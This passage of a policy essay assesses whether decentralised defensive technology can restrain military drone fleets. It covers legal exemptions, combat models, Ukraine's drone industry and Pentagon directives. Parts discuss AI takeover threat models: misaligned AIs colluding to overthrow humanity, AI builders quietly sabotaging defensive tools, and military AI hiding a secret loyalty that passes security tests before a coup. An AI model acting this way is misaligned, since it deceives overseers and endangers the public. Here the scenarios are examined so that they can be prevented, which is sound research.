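The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with a wider membership, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention contains two relevant exclusions. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The exclusion for national defence has no such condition and reads in full: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

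Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the national security clause as a "blanket exemption" that covers private companies as well as public bodies. The phrase better describes the sentence on defence. The European Commission (2025) points out that this sentence follows the Council of Europe's founding Statute, so the negotiators may have had little choice. The defence exemption is therefore weak evidence that governments considered military AI and decided to exempt it.

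The convention doesn't yet bind the countries with the largest fleets. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in October 2026. The United States had signed, but only the EU had ratified the convention. China was not on the list.

In April 2025 the White House budget office (OMB) told federal agencies to follow minimum risk practices for "high-impact AI", meaning AI that could significantly affect the public. The rules exclude AI in national security systems and leave it to guidance from the Defense Department, according to Thomson Reuters' *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025). President Biden's earlier rules had the same exclusion, so administrations of both parties have adopted it.

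The department also drafts the main rule on the autonomous weapons it buys for American forces. A presidential memorandum described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) tells the secretary to issue an updated directive on autonomy in weapon systems. The memorandum also calls for AI systems that are robust, steerable and controllable, with clear accountability under the constitutional chain of command.

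The War Department can also set aside some of its own requirements. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth has created a team that can waive requirements that slow down AI, unless they are in statute. He named testing and evaluation among the barriers. It is unclear whether the team would ever waive the rules on autonomous weapons, but a safeguard that exists only in a directive, not in statute, depends on the continuing support of the department's leaders.

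Armed forces are exempt from many general AI rules, but some laws still apply to them. In practice, these exemptions leave people outside the government without an independent body that has the power to inspect a system and order changes. Congress or a European parliament could create such a body for military AI, but defensive tools cannot.

### Money and the power to say no

The funding comparison is less precise than the argument suggests. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin names two organisations, Balvi and CryptoRelief, that began with an accidental windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency, in 2021. Balvi has paid for work on germ-killing lamps, cheap air-quality monitors, open-source vaccines and software that looks for early signs of epidemics, but Buterin does not give Balvi's total spending. The Pentagon's drone group, DAWG, has $1 billion in the ordinary budget request for 2027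 and can ask for more every year. Balvi's donors are unlikely to match that annually.

But Balvi's funding is a small part of what the world spends on technologies that d/acc favours. Governments buy vaccines, companies pay for computer security, and solar power is a huge commercial market. Together these very probably receive far more money than DAWG. How large d/acc looks therefore depends on whether one counts only self-described d/acc projects or all spending on the technologies it favours.

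Neither count provides much information about the fleet, because spending on air filters doesn't reduce spending on drones. If Balvi's budget were a hundred times larger, people would breathe cleaner air, but the Pentagon could still order the same number of drones.

Gitcoin Grants, a programme in Buterin's own community that he advised, illustrates the problem. It gives out money by quadratic funding, in which a shared pool tops up donations and favours projects with many small donors. Donors could support projects they liked but had no way to oppose those they thought harmful. Buterin observed that, taken to the extreme, a fully neutral system would fund both sides of a war. He therefore proposed letting people pay a dollar to reduce a project's funding, an idea that many people hated.

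Buterin concluded that decentralised ways of dealing with harm to others are socially very hard to create, and that even democratic organisations often leave such decisions to a central board. This is a serious problem for the hope that communities will restrain arsenals through their own funding decisions. A legislature can refuse to pay for a weapon, but a decentralised fund has no similar control over a state's fleet, because the fleet never needed its money.

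Defensive tools can also be hard to fund. Buterin writes in *d/acc* that avoiding central points of control interferes with many ordinary business models, so projects often need continuing support from donors. Companies keep most of the leading work in fields such as vaccines and medical hardware proprietary. Buterin is experimenting with better ways to fund open projects. A government, by contrast, can pay for its weapons by taxing everyone, including people who oppose them.

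### What Buterin conceded in 2025

Buterin's two 2025 essays support much of the argument. In January he wrote that he considered militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe because, over the past half-century of biological research, they had been willing to do scary things and had easily made mistakes. He added that military use of AI was already advancing rapidly in Ukraine and Gaza.

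The first safety policy Buterin considered was legal liability, which lets people sue when AI causes harm. He liked that it does not require guessing which technologies will be dangerous. One version would make owners liable if an AI system hijacks their equipment to do something catastrophic. If this applied to a drone fleet, the military that owned it would have a strong reason to secure its network. But Buterin acknowledged that liability does not solve the problem of militaries and other "above-the-law" actors. States generally decide when people can sue them, so the owners of the most dangerous equipment may be able to avoid paying damages.

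In the same essay he listed three ways an AI system might take over the world and matched each with a defence. It might hack computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another. Computer security would stop an AI system from breaking into a military network. The list has no separate entry for a government that deliberately gives an AI system control of weapons. Persuasion might contribute to that decision, but so might an ordinary wish to react faster than an enemy.

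Buterin was blunter in July 2025 in *My response to AI 2027*, which answers a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one version of that scenario, a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030 and uses drones against the survivors. Buterin argued that better defences could make such an attack fail. He also said it would be good to slow down superintelligent AI, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced computing hardware. But he considered "military-adjacent actors" the primary source of risk and expected them to push hard for an exemption. He wrote that "this must not be allowed" because progress confined to the military might increase the danger.

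A treaty that exempted military laboratories could be worse than no treaty. It would slow down universities and civilian companies, including some that were developing defences, while military research carried on. Armed forces would then be further ahead of the people who might need protection from them.

Buterin's optimism about defence also depended on several conditions. Local authorities would have to run physical security, including defence against drones, and an AI system must not control all of those authorities. The AI must also be unable to hack every region's defences at once, or to dominate public information so completely that nobody tries to resist. He was unsure whether control would be local, since governments could choose locally developed and open-source technology or could "get lazy and all depend on Palantir", an American company that sells data software to armies and police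 forces.

This supports much of the argument, but Buterin still thinks people can prevent a military exemption. He does not explain who would prevent it. Vaccines and cryptographic proofs can't stop a government from exempting its military, so governments would have to agree to bind their own forces. He prefers restraints built into AI chips, partly because they would make exemptions harder to grant, but governments would have to require those too.

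### One fleet and every tool

To see where the tools could help, suppose a government orders 10,000 attack drones to guard its border. A contractor builds them, and the army runs them all from one network. Four years later, a new president sends them against a rebellious city whose people have everything d/acc recommends.

Only protection against manipulation has much to offer when the government is deciding whether to buy autonomous weapons. Something like Community Notes could correct an exaggerated claim about the enemy's numbers. Buterin also likes prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, and legislators might have learned from one that a programme such as Replicator would miss its deadline. In his July essay he suggests that politicians and officials should be among the first to have good information tools. These tools can help only if politicians and officials are willing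 to listen and the relevant facts are not secret. If the threat at the border is real, better information may well strengthen the case for buying.

Defensive tools do even less to limit the fleet while it is being built. Good computer security protects the contractor's designs from theft and sabotage, which mainly helps the contractor finish the fleet.

Computer security matters most for controlling the finished fleet. The army can use it to check that orders are authentic and that nobody has altered the drones' software. These checks could stop a foreign hacker, a group of plotters without the right credentials or a misaligned AI system trying to break in. Officers might also use an independent AI assistant to spot a forged video or a manipulative argument. But the army has to agree to use these protections, and once the new president lawfully takes command, they make it more likely that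 the fleet will carry out his orders.

Decentralized tools let residents protect themselves without the army's permission when the drones attack, but none of those described here stops a warhead. Local power and food can keep a hospital open and reduce deaths during a siege. Satellite internet may keep the city connected, provided the company that runs it does not switch it off. Secure phones make it harder for the army to find particular people, and residents can publish evidence that exposes a false reason for the attack.

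Protection against disease helps only if the drones carry a biological weapon, but it has an advantage the other defences lack. Several partial measures can together stop an epidemic, because it dies out once each case causes fewer than one more on average. In his July essay, Buterin estimates that better air could cut transmission fourfold, rapid testing and quarantine threefold, and a mild boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it 18-fold. If each case would otherwise infect ten people, it would now infect about 0.6, and the outbreak would end.

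Unlike a disease, drones do not spread from victim to victim. If a city stops half of them, the other half still arrive, and the attacker can send twice as many next time. Buterin acknowledges that his arguments about disease do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones. He says only that such drones could not achieve a sudden, clean victory and that it is intuitively clearer how to defend against them. He may be right, but he offers no calculation for drones like the one for disease.

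Nobody has tested these combinations in a real fleet, so the entries in the table are judgements based on how the tools work.

| Tools | Decision to buy | Construction | Control | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient infrastructure | Slight: may reduce the perceived need, if ministers agree | None | None | Real: keeps power, food and communications going, if residents and suppliers agree |
| Protection against disease | None | None | None | Only against biological weapons, if residents and building owners agree |
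| Computer security | None | Protects designs but does not limit the fleet, if the contractor agrees | Real: keeps intruders out, if the military agrees | Some: protects phones and civilian networks, if users and operators agree |
| Protection against manipulation | Some: corrects false claims, if voters and legislators listen | Slight: may publicise faults, if insiders disclose them | Some: helps officers spot forgeries, if the military agrees | Some: exposes false pretexts, if the public listens |

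Whose consent a defensive tool needs matters as much as its effects. Before an attack, the most useful tool works only if the organisation that owns the drones helps. Residents can act on their own mainly once they are targets. An independent court or legislature could require the army to secure its network earlier, but the restraint would then come from the court or legislature.

### Making people harder to harm

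A supporter of d/acc could accept every entry in the table and still deny that the table counts against the programme. Buterin never promised to stop governments from building arsenals. In his July essay, he wants defence to do more to "armor the sheep" and less to hunt down all the wolves. A vaccine hasn't failed just because a weapons laboratory stays open, and by the same standard, the defensive tools have succeeded if more people in the rebellious city survive.

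This reply also explains why Buterin does not want a single powerful body to police every arsenal. Such a body would need surveillance and force on an enormous scale. He fears that a powerful AI system could take over defences of that kind and use them to attack, which nobody could do with a city's own power supply.

The reply is largely right about what d/acc promises, so the four premises show only that we shouldn't expect defensive tools to limit what a government buys, not that we should abandon them. Still, Buterin invited the larger expectation. In *My techno-optimism*, he describes the drunk dictator with a robot army just before he introduces d/acc, so readers could reasonably suppose that d/acc was meant to help with that danger as well as with plagues and scams.

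His image of armour also fits some threats much better than others. In the same essay he admits that defensive technology does not work in every domain, and that nobody wants a world where everyone has to wear "literal body armor". Clean air protects people from a virus while they go about their lives, but protecting them from an armed drone may mean keeping them indoors or underground, which is close to the world he wanted to avoid.

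A government can also use a fleet to deter protest without firing on anyone. Many people will stay away if they know that drones can find them and will carry out any order to shoot. Batteries and vaccines do little to reduce that fear, and they do not restore the possibility that a soldier would refuse to shoot.

Protecting a city from drones would require some way to jam them or shoot them down. Buterin seems to recognise this when he includes drone defence in the physical security that local authorities should run. Drone defence would extend d/acc beyond filters and solar panels to military hardware.

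## The decentralist reply: spread the means of defence

In his July 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin hopes that if many independent groups can each resist, even the strongest power would struggle to defeat them all and might decide not to try. He can therefore include drone defence in his programme without expecting it to stop a great power from arming itself. A government could go on buying drones while its neighbours and citizens became harder to conquer.

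Dispersed defence is only part of Buterin's plan. He also wants a treaty to slow the most advanced AI, with no exemption for armed forces. His argument is about an attack by a misaligned AI, and parts of it change when the attacker is a government with limited aims.

### Denying a clean victory

In the scenario's worst ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains enormous economic and military power while everyone else's defences barely improve. Buterin finds this inconsistent. In the same scenario, doctors can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029, so people outside the leading project would presumably have much better tools too. He writes that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then.

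He thinks a full biological attack would still be extremely dangerous, and he doesn't expect a clean victory for humans. But he thinks a high chance of at least partial failure could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, presumably because it would have a lot to lose. A local defence could therefore be worth having even if it saved only some of the people it covered.

Buterin also concludes that a single dominant AI is dangerous even if its makers mean well, because nobody could resist it if it went wrong. Defence looks unrealistic to him precisely when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He therefore wants technology to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power, and he thinks the urge to beat China at any cost increases the danger.

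As Buterin explained to 80,000 Hours in 2024, whether others can keep up depends on how AI improves. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, a developer with a 10 per cent lead keeps it, but if growth is faster than exponential, the lead widens. In the worst case, someone makes a sudden leap, such as a hundredfold gain in computing power, and uses it to find all the other improvements before anyone else does. Buterin asked whether competitors would stay close to one another, but did not claim to know.

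Drone fleets grow more slowly than software, as Replicator's missed deadline showed. Other countries would probably have years to respond to a large American or Chinese buildup. But if a state already owns the drones and lacks only the software to direct them as a swarm, a single update could make its fleet far more powerful.

### What has to stay independent

The decentralist reply depends on Buterin's three preconditions: local control of physical security, defences that a single AI cannot hack all at once, and public information that that AI does not dominate.

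The precondition about local control matters most for drones, and Buterin offers the least guidance on how to achieve it. Some police forces today have a strong national command and others are local. He expects AI to change security so rapidly that decisions over the next few years will settle the pattern, and writes that "we need to just make the right choice". But governments make this choice, including those whose fleets people might fear. The Pentagon is currently moving the other way, towards a single command for autonomous warfare.

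Buterin gives more detailed reasons for optimism about defence against hacking. An attacker with sole access to a superhuman bug-finder would have a large advantage at first. Once such tools are widely available, developers can find the flaws before they release their software, or prove mathematically that critical code does what they specified. Some bugs would remain because people find it hard to state exactly what they want a program to do. Buterin thinks this difficulty does not apply to a requirement as simple as preventing an intruder from taking over the system keeping people alive. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most experts.

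To protect people from manipulation, he wants them to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese phone app that helps people check links and rumours. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo (2025) objected that in the scenario's worst ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The personal assistants would have the same problem as the system they were supposed to guard against.

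In the discussion below the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk who had not yet read Buterin's essay, doubted the general hope that defence will arrive in time. He asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built one beforehand. He added that even Covid had not led to massive investment in early defences. This is a fair objection to any plan that needs wide adoption, although Buterin thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make the main decisions.

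### France against an army of robots

Kokotajlo agreed with much of the essay, including the worry about building a single AI hegemon. He argued that local defences might prevent a sudden knockout blow, but that stopping Consensus-1 from winning the physical war would take more than a French power grid that can resist hacking. France would have to defeat a huge force of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies.

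The distinction matters even more when the attacker is a state. Consensus-1 wants to eliminate humanity, so it would fail if even a few regions survived. Most governments go to war for much smaller aims. An army can take a province or overthrow a government while people elsewhere keep resisting, and its leaders may be satisfied with that.

Kokotajlo also questioned the preference for protecting potential victims ("armour") over stopping attackers ("hunting wolves"). He agreed that armour is better where it works, but argued that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't feasibly protect everyone from being killed. He would choose between the two approaches case by case. Armed drones look more like murder than like disease, which would favour stopping the attackers.

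Another problem was who would build the defences. Abram Demski, another participant, pointed out that the best AI systems in the scenario all belong to one coalition, so they could refuse to develop a tool that threatened their plans, or make a poor version of it. Kokotajlo imagined them publicly funding every defensive project except the ones that would work. Tom Davidson, who was more hopeful, suggested asking human experts for their own list of the best projects and treating a conspicuous gap in the AI's list as a warning. Even without misaligned AI, a government could fund defences selectively, paying generously for vaccines while discouraging anything that could shoot down its own drones.

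They also disagreed about whether a short delay would matter. Kokotajlo feared that a trustworthy AI six months behind the leader would lose. Davidson replied that physical infrastructure takes years to roll out, so a six-month delay might not matter much. Davidson's view seems more plausible for a fleet of drones, which must be manufactured.

### Several AI suppliers inside one military

Lukas Finnveden noticed that Buterin's precondition about local security was meant to answer the point about France. If the precondition held, Consensus-1 might not control a unified military even in the United States. Finnveden was sceptical, because he thought American police forces with AI would be no match for the national military. He suggested dividing control within the military. The government will plausibly want several companies to supply its AI, so different units could use different systems,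 and one rogue system would not control them all.

The Pentagon already buys from several companies, and it picked seven to write Replicator's software. But buying from seven companies doesn't keep their systems separate, and Lieutenant General Marks wants to standardise drones and their controls, which would make separation harder. Kokotajlo accepted that the United States could build an arsenal that would survive one company's AI proving misaligned, but he did not expect it to, partly because the precaution would slow the country down in its race with China.

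Finnveden himself raised the deeper objection that AI systems with entirely separate histories might all end up misaligned, and could then collude to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Demski wrote that even if there were thousands of leading AI companies, they would all be training their systems with similar methods and data, which is a reason to expect the systems to share faults.

Davidson asked why the systems would strike a deal with one another rather than with humans. Any one of them could expose the rest for a reward. He argued that people are better placed to keep promises because they can bind themselves through legal institutions, whereas an AI that plans to break the law gives its partners little reason to trust it. Successful revolutionaries often turn on each other for the same reason. Finnveden favoured offering AIs deals with humans but did not think this would reliably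 prevent a takeover. People might not offer enough, and they might be unable to judge which of several far more intelligent systems was telling the truth.

The disagreement is about capture by misaligned AI, and nobody can settle it by observing today's drones. Using several suppliers would do much less against misuse by a lawful commander, because loyal systems from seven companies would carry out a valid order just as readily as a loyal system from one. It would also require the military's consent.

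### Ten zones with a shared weakness

An invented example shows how much depends on independence. Suppose a country has ten zones, each with its own defences, and each has a 0.2 probability of holding out against an attack. Each zone therefore falls with probability 0.8. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that all ten fall is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

Ten weak defences thus give the country an 89 per cent chance that at least one zone survives. Suppose instead that all ten zones run the same software, and their survival depends only on whether the attacker finds a flaw in it. Then either all the zones survive or all of them fall, and the chance of losing them all rises from 11 to 80 per cent.

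Real zones would probably fall in between. If there is an even chance that the outcome depends on a weakness they all share, the probability of losing all ten is halfway between the two figures, or about 0.45. Adding ten more zones would reduce it only to about 0.41, whereas with full independence the same addition would reduce it to about 0.01. A planner who already has ten zones would do better to make them less alike than to add more.

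On average, two of the ten zones hold and eight fall, whether or not the zones are independent. Independence is a serious obstacle for an attacker that has to destroy everyone, but it makes no difference to a government that wants to subdue one rebellious city. The government has a 0.8 probability of success either way.

### When the attacker can concentrate

The 0.2 in that example was an assumption. In a war, a zone's chance of holding depends heavily on how many machines the attacker sends against it.

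The engineer Frederick Lanchester developed a simple model of this problem during the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives its main result in a few lines. Let R and G be the numbers of units on the two sides, red and green. Let r be the number of green units that one red unit destroys in a given time, and let g be the corresponding figure for green. If every unit can aim at any enemy unit, losses follow two equations:

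dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, a result known as the square law. Doubling the effectiveness of every drone doubles a fleet's strength, but doubling the number of drones quadruples it, because the extra drones both do more damage and give the enemy more targets to destroy.

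Here is a second invented example. An attacker with 1,000 drones fights ten defending forces of 100, one after another, and all the drones are equally good. After the first battle the attacker has about 995 left. After the tenth, it has:

√(1,000² − 10 × 100²) = √900,000 ≈ 949

The attacker has destroyed 1,000 drones and lost only 51. If the defenders had fought together, the two sides would have wiped each other out. Fighting separately, the ten defending forces would need drones ten times as effective as the attacker's to destroy its whole force. France faces this difficulty in Kokotajlo's objection.

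The attacker's advantage depends on taking the zones one at a time. MacKay notes that if both sides split up and fight identical battles at the same time, the outcome is the same as in one large battle. The zones could therefore reduce the attacker's advantage by all resisting at once, or by sending drones to whichever zone is under attack. But this requires close coordination, and a shared command could become the single weak point that dispersal was meant to remove.

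An attacker would also have little reason to spread its forces evenly. Slavík and Švígler (2026), in *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields*, studied how to divide a fixed force among separate battles when units cannot move between them afterwards. They found that, under the square law, a commander maximises enemy losses by sending each battlefield either just enough units to eliminate the defenders or none at all, with at most one exception. Suppose the attacker has only 500 drones for the ten zones. Sending 50 to each would destroy about 134 defending drones, whereas sending 100 to each of five zones would destroy 500. Buterin could count the five untouched zones as denying the attacker a clean victory, but the other five would have lost all their defending drones.

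Scattered defenders do better when the attacker cannot see them. A force that has to fire blindly into an area gains strength only in proportion to its numbers, and loses strength as its targets spread over more ground. Under this linear law, ten forces of 100 fighting in turn would do as much damage as one force of 1,000. One-way attack drones may also fit the linear law better, since each can strike at most once. Dispersed defenders could therefore benefit more from hiding and moving than from matching the attacker's weapons.

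### How well the square law fits real battles

The battle of Iwo Jima, in which American forces captured the Pacific island from Japan in 1945, seems to be the strongest case for the square law, but it is weak evidence for that law in particular because other laws also fit it well. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 re-analysis in which the square law achieved an R² of 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The linear law scored 0.90 in the same analysis. The logarithmic law scored 0.94, even though it makes a side's losses depend on its own numbers and ignores the enemy's.

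Large land battles fit the square law much worse. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) examines the battle of Kursk, fought between Germany and the Soviet Union in 1943. An earlier study it summarises found an R² of 0.62 for the linear law and only 0.29 for the square law. In the paper's own analysis, the ratio of the two sides' losses moved in the opposite direction from what the square law predicts. For most of the battle, the amount of German small-arms fire was also unrelated to the number of German soldiers, which contradicts the model's basic assumption that more soldiers do more shooting.

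Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted the German offensive of late 1944. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine tests on its historical data, none of which established the square law. MacKay is not surprised by the poor record, because the model describes constant slaughter without tactics, whereas battles with good daily records are more likely to consist of many different small engagements.

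The 949 survivors illustrate why concentration can help, but they are not a forecast. Terrain, surprise and good cover could easily matter more than numbers, and a well-hidden defender might need far less than a tenfold advantage in quality. An attacker who destroyed the defenders' drones on the ground might lose even fewer than 51. These battles are also an uncertain guide to drone warfare, since they involved soldiers and tanks.

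### Ukraine's dispersed drone makers

Ukraine provides better evidence about drones, although it has dispersed their manufacture more than their command. Meduza's *Why Ukraine's defense industry may have hit a ceiling* (2026) reports that the country made a few hundred drones in 2022 and about 2 million in 2024, and expects to make about 7 million in 2026. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) quotes President Volodymyr Zelensky in July as claiming 10 million a year, with a target of 20 million, though he may have meant capacity rather than output. Even 7 million is more than 20 times the 300,000 small attack drones that Senator Wicker expected the American programme to reach by 2027.

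More than 1,300 companies share the industry's funding, according to MacDonald (2026), in *Ukraine Is Racing to Keep Its Booming Defense Industry From Stalling*. Many are start-ups that design a product quickly, some of them using open-source autopilots, then test it at the front and adapt it to soldiers' needs. Some of the buying is also dispersed, because individual commanders can order equipment themselves or accept it as donations, according to Коммерсантъ's *WSJ* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of MacDonald's article. Volunteers and small firms therefore have a real influence over what the army uses, which people in most countries don't have.

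Ukraine's drone makers still depend on governments. European funding paid for much of the industry's growth. Novinky's *Vyrobíme 20 milionů dronů ročně, když spojenci pomohou, slibují Ukrajinci* reports that Ukraine says it could make up to 20 million drones a year, but only with enough money from its allies. The drones mostly go to a national army fighting under one government. Buterin's precondition is more demanding, because it requires many separate authorities to run their own physical security.

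Parts could be another common weakness because, as Senator Reed described, China dominates in components. If hundreds of workshops buy their motors from the same few Chinese factories, one export ban could stop them all, much as one software flaw brings down all ten zones in the invented example. Counting companies therefore probably overstates how independent Ukraine's production is.

Small firms helped Ukraine's army test many designs early in the war, but there are now so many of them that growth is harder. Nico Woods, a former US Navy officer who has advised the Ukrainian government on defence production, told the *Wall Street Journal* that many of them only add to the competition for funding. Skilled workers are scarce because so many are abroad or at the front. Ukraine cannot build its Neptune missiles, among its best, on the scale of Russian missile production, and it still depends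 on Western deliveries of air defence systems. Its dispersed industry has been extremely good at making cheap drones but much worse at supplying the expensive equipment that protects cities from missiles.

Meduza reports that Russian strikes also make it harder for factories to find room to expand, because property owners do not want their buildings to become targets. Some companies have therefore moved part of their work abroad. Ark Robotics, which makes ground robots, has its headquarters and a factory in Estonia, and Swarmer, which writes software for autonomous drones, is now based in Texas. Work done abroad is further from Russian missiles but subject to the laws of other governments. Moving also brings these companies closer to larger customers, so a company that began by helping Ukraine defend itself may end up supplying the fleet of a great power.

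Ukraine's drone makers, together with Western weapons and a large conventional army, have helped deny Russia a clean victory in a war now in its fifth year. But Ukraine made almost no weapons of its own when Russia invaded, so Russian planners had no dispersed drone industry to take into account. The war is therefore good evidence that dispersed production can help a country hold out, but it provides much less evidence that it would deter an attack. Russia also still has more weapons and a wider variety of them.

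### Whether better defence slows a rival's buildup

When one country arms for its own protection, its neighbour may feel less safe and arm in response, leaving both worse off. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that its severity depends on whether defence is easier than attack and whether governments can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. When both are true, a country can protect itself without frightening anyone, but when neither is, even a peaceful government has reason to arm quickly and perhaps to strike first.

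Buterin mentions the security dilemma as a reason to strengthen the defences of potential victims. A country that tries to hunt down every possible threat will itself look threatening unless it already rules the world. Air filters and village solar panels avoid this problem because other countries would not mistake them for preparations to invade.

Drones are harder to classify. A short-range interceptor that can only chase other drones is fairly reassuring, but Ukraine's industry now makes weapons with a much longer reach. In November 2026, Ukrainian forces used the Neptune to partly destroy a bridge between Russia and occupied Crimea. They were defending their country and had good reason to attack the bridge, but in peacetime a neighbour would have trouble telling whether weapons with that reach were for defence. A supporter of d/acc who wants dispersed defence to calm a rival would have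 to choose short-range weapons and accept that they could not hit the bases from which an attack came.

The number of drones needed to overcome a defence also affects how a rival responds. In the second invented example, an attacker needs only 317 drones to beat the ten separate forces in turn. If the defenders make their drones twice as effective, the attacker needs 448, about 41 per cent more. Under the linear law, it would need twice as many. A rich government might well buy 41 per cent more drones, but it is more likely to give up if it has to buy twice as many. Defences that are scattered but easy to see could therefore encourage a larger buildup, while well-hidden ones might discourage it.

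There is little sign in the actual buildups that defence leads a rival to stop building. Replicator was a response to China's greater numbers. Chinese leaders could respond to Paparo's plan for the Taiwan Strait by abandoning the idea of an invasion or by buying more drones to clear the way for one. Russia has not cut back as Ukraine's output has grown, but a country at war has little reason to, so its behaviour is a poor guide to peacetime.

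The dilemma may be worst within a country. If a city bought equipment to jam or shoot down military drones, the national government could see this as preparation for a revolt, and might order more drones or ban the equipment. The local authorities in Buterin's plan would then need the government's permission to buy defences against its drones.

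## The case for relying on law, budgets and treaties

A city that needs its government's permission to buy defences against that government's drones is in a weak position. Some people conclude that real restraint has to come from institutions with authority over the government, above all legislatures, which control its budget, and treaties with other governments. They focus more on what the state may buy and who commands its weapons than on how well a city can resist.

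### When soldiers refuse

Rulers have always needed the cooperation of the people who carry their weapons. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin counts the opening of the Berlin Wall among the events that this dependence made possible. He also quotes a pseudonymous writer, 0xAlpha, who points out that even Hitler had to spend years persuading Germans to fight. 0xAlpha argues that a commander with an army of machines could treat war as a game of chess and ignore the feelings of the pieces.

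One person's judgment has sometimes mattered a great deal. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, saw a warning that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Protocol required him to report it, and Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours says that doing so would almost certainly have set off a retaliatory strike. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and correctly concluded that the system had failed.

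But a single refusal often changes nothing. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, the troops went in, and a court martial sent him to prison. Refusal probably protects people mostly as a threat. A ruler who can't tell how many soldiers will disobey has to look for units he trusts and sound out their officers, which takes time and gives somebody a chance to leak the plan. Machines that always obey would end that uncertainty, even if they were no crueller than the soldiers they replaced.

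*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, develops this worry by describing several ways a small group might seize a country, including an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. The people who build military AI could give it a secret loyalty, so that robots pass their security tests and carry out a coup after the army deploys them. A few officials could also gain sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

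Their remedies are mostly rules for institutions. They want AI developers to block uses that would help a coup and audit their systems for hidden loyalties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, watch the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. For an army, this means machines built to follow the law rather than one person's orders, and a fleet that no small group can command alone.

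The argument is about AI more capable than the software in today's drones. American small attack drones still need pilots, so a president who wanted to turn thousands of them on a city would need the cooperation of many people. The swarm software that the Pentagon's Replicator program failed to obtain would remove most of that need. Commanders have good military reasons to want this software, but it would also appeal to someone plotting such an attack.

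### Building refusal into the machine

If soldiers can refuse illegal orders, perhaps the AI systems that replace them could too. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents that refuse to break the law even when their users order them to. They worry particularly about governments acquiring "AI henchmen", agents loyal to a superior and indifferent to the law.

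The software that commands a fleet is a better place than a small drone to check whether an order to fire is lawful. A drone's camera may show a crowd, but whether the order is lawful usually depends on facts a camera can't show, such as who the people are and what they have done. The fleet's software could, for example, block the launch of a thousand drones over an American city unless officials from more than one institution had approved the mission.

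Commanders can reasonably object that an enemy who learned what makes the software refuse could fake those conditions during a battle. The army could answer this by applying the strictest checks only at home, where a few hours' delay would rarely lose a war. But whoever writes the rules could still change them later.

Law-following machines would also carry out bad orders that are legal or look legal. The Insurrection Act allows an American president to send troops against a rebellion, and courts have traditionally given presidents wide latitude in deciding when one exists. A machine would probably treat that decision as lawful. Harald Jäger, the officer who opened the first crossing in the Berlin Wall on 9 November 1989, had no order to open it and no clear legal authority, so a law-following machine in his place would have kept the gate shut.

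Building refusal into autonomous weapons would restore only part of what soldiers provide. It could stop a plainly illegal massacre, which would be a major benefit. But someone with power over the army would have to require it, and the current rule for American forces does not require it.

### How Directive 3000.09 works

The Pentagon issued its first policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets out a process that runs from design to use:

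1. The service that wants the weapon decides whether it needs a special review. Semi-autonomous weapons do not. Neither do some supervised autonomous weapons that attack only objects, such as a crewed ship's defences against incoming missiles.
2. Before formal development, three senior officials must approve any other autonomous weapon: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows for human judgement, and that the weapon will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot finish within the intended time and area.
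3. The service tests the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and tries to hack it.
4. Before troops receive it, the under secretary for acquisition takes the research chief's place and the three officials decide again. By now the service must have demonstrated what it earlier only planned, including that it can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.
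5. If the service later makes a substantial change to the algorithms, the mission, the targets or the surroundings, the weapon needs both approvals again.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive both approvals at the request of any of the officials involved.

None of this prohibits autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. It gives the armed forces a way to acquire them. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, though it may well be current practice.

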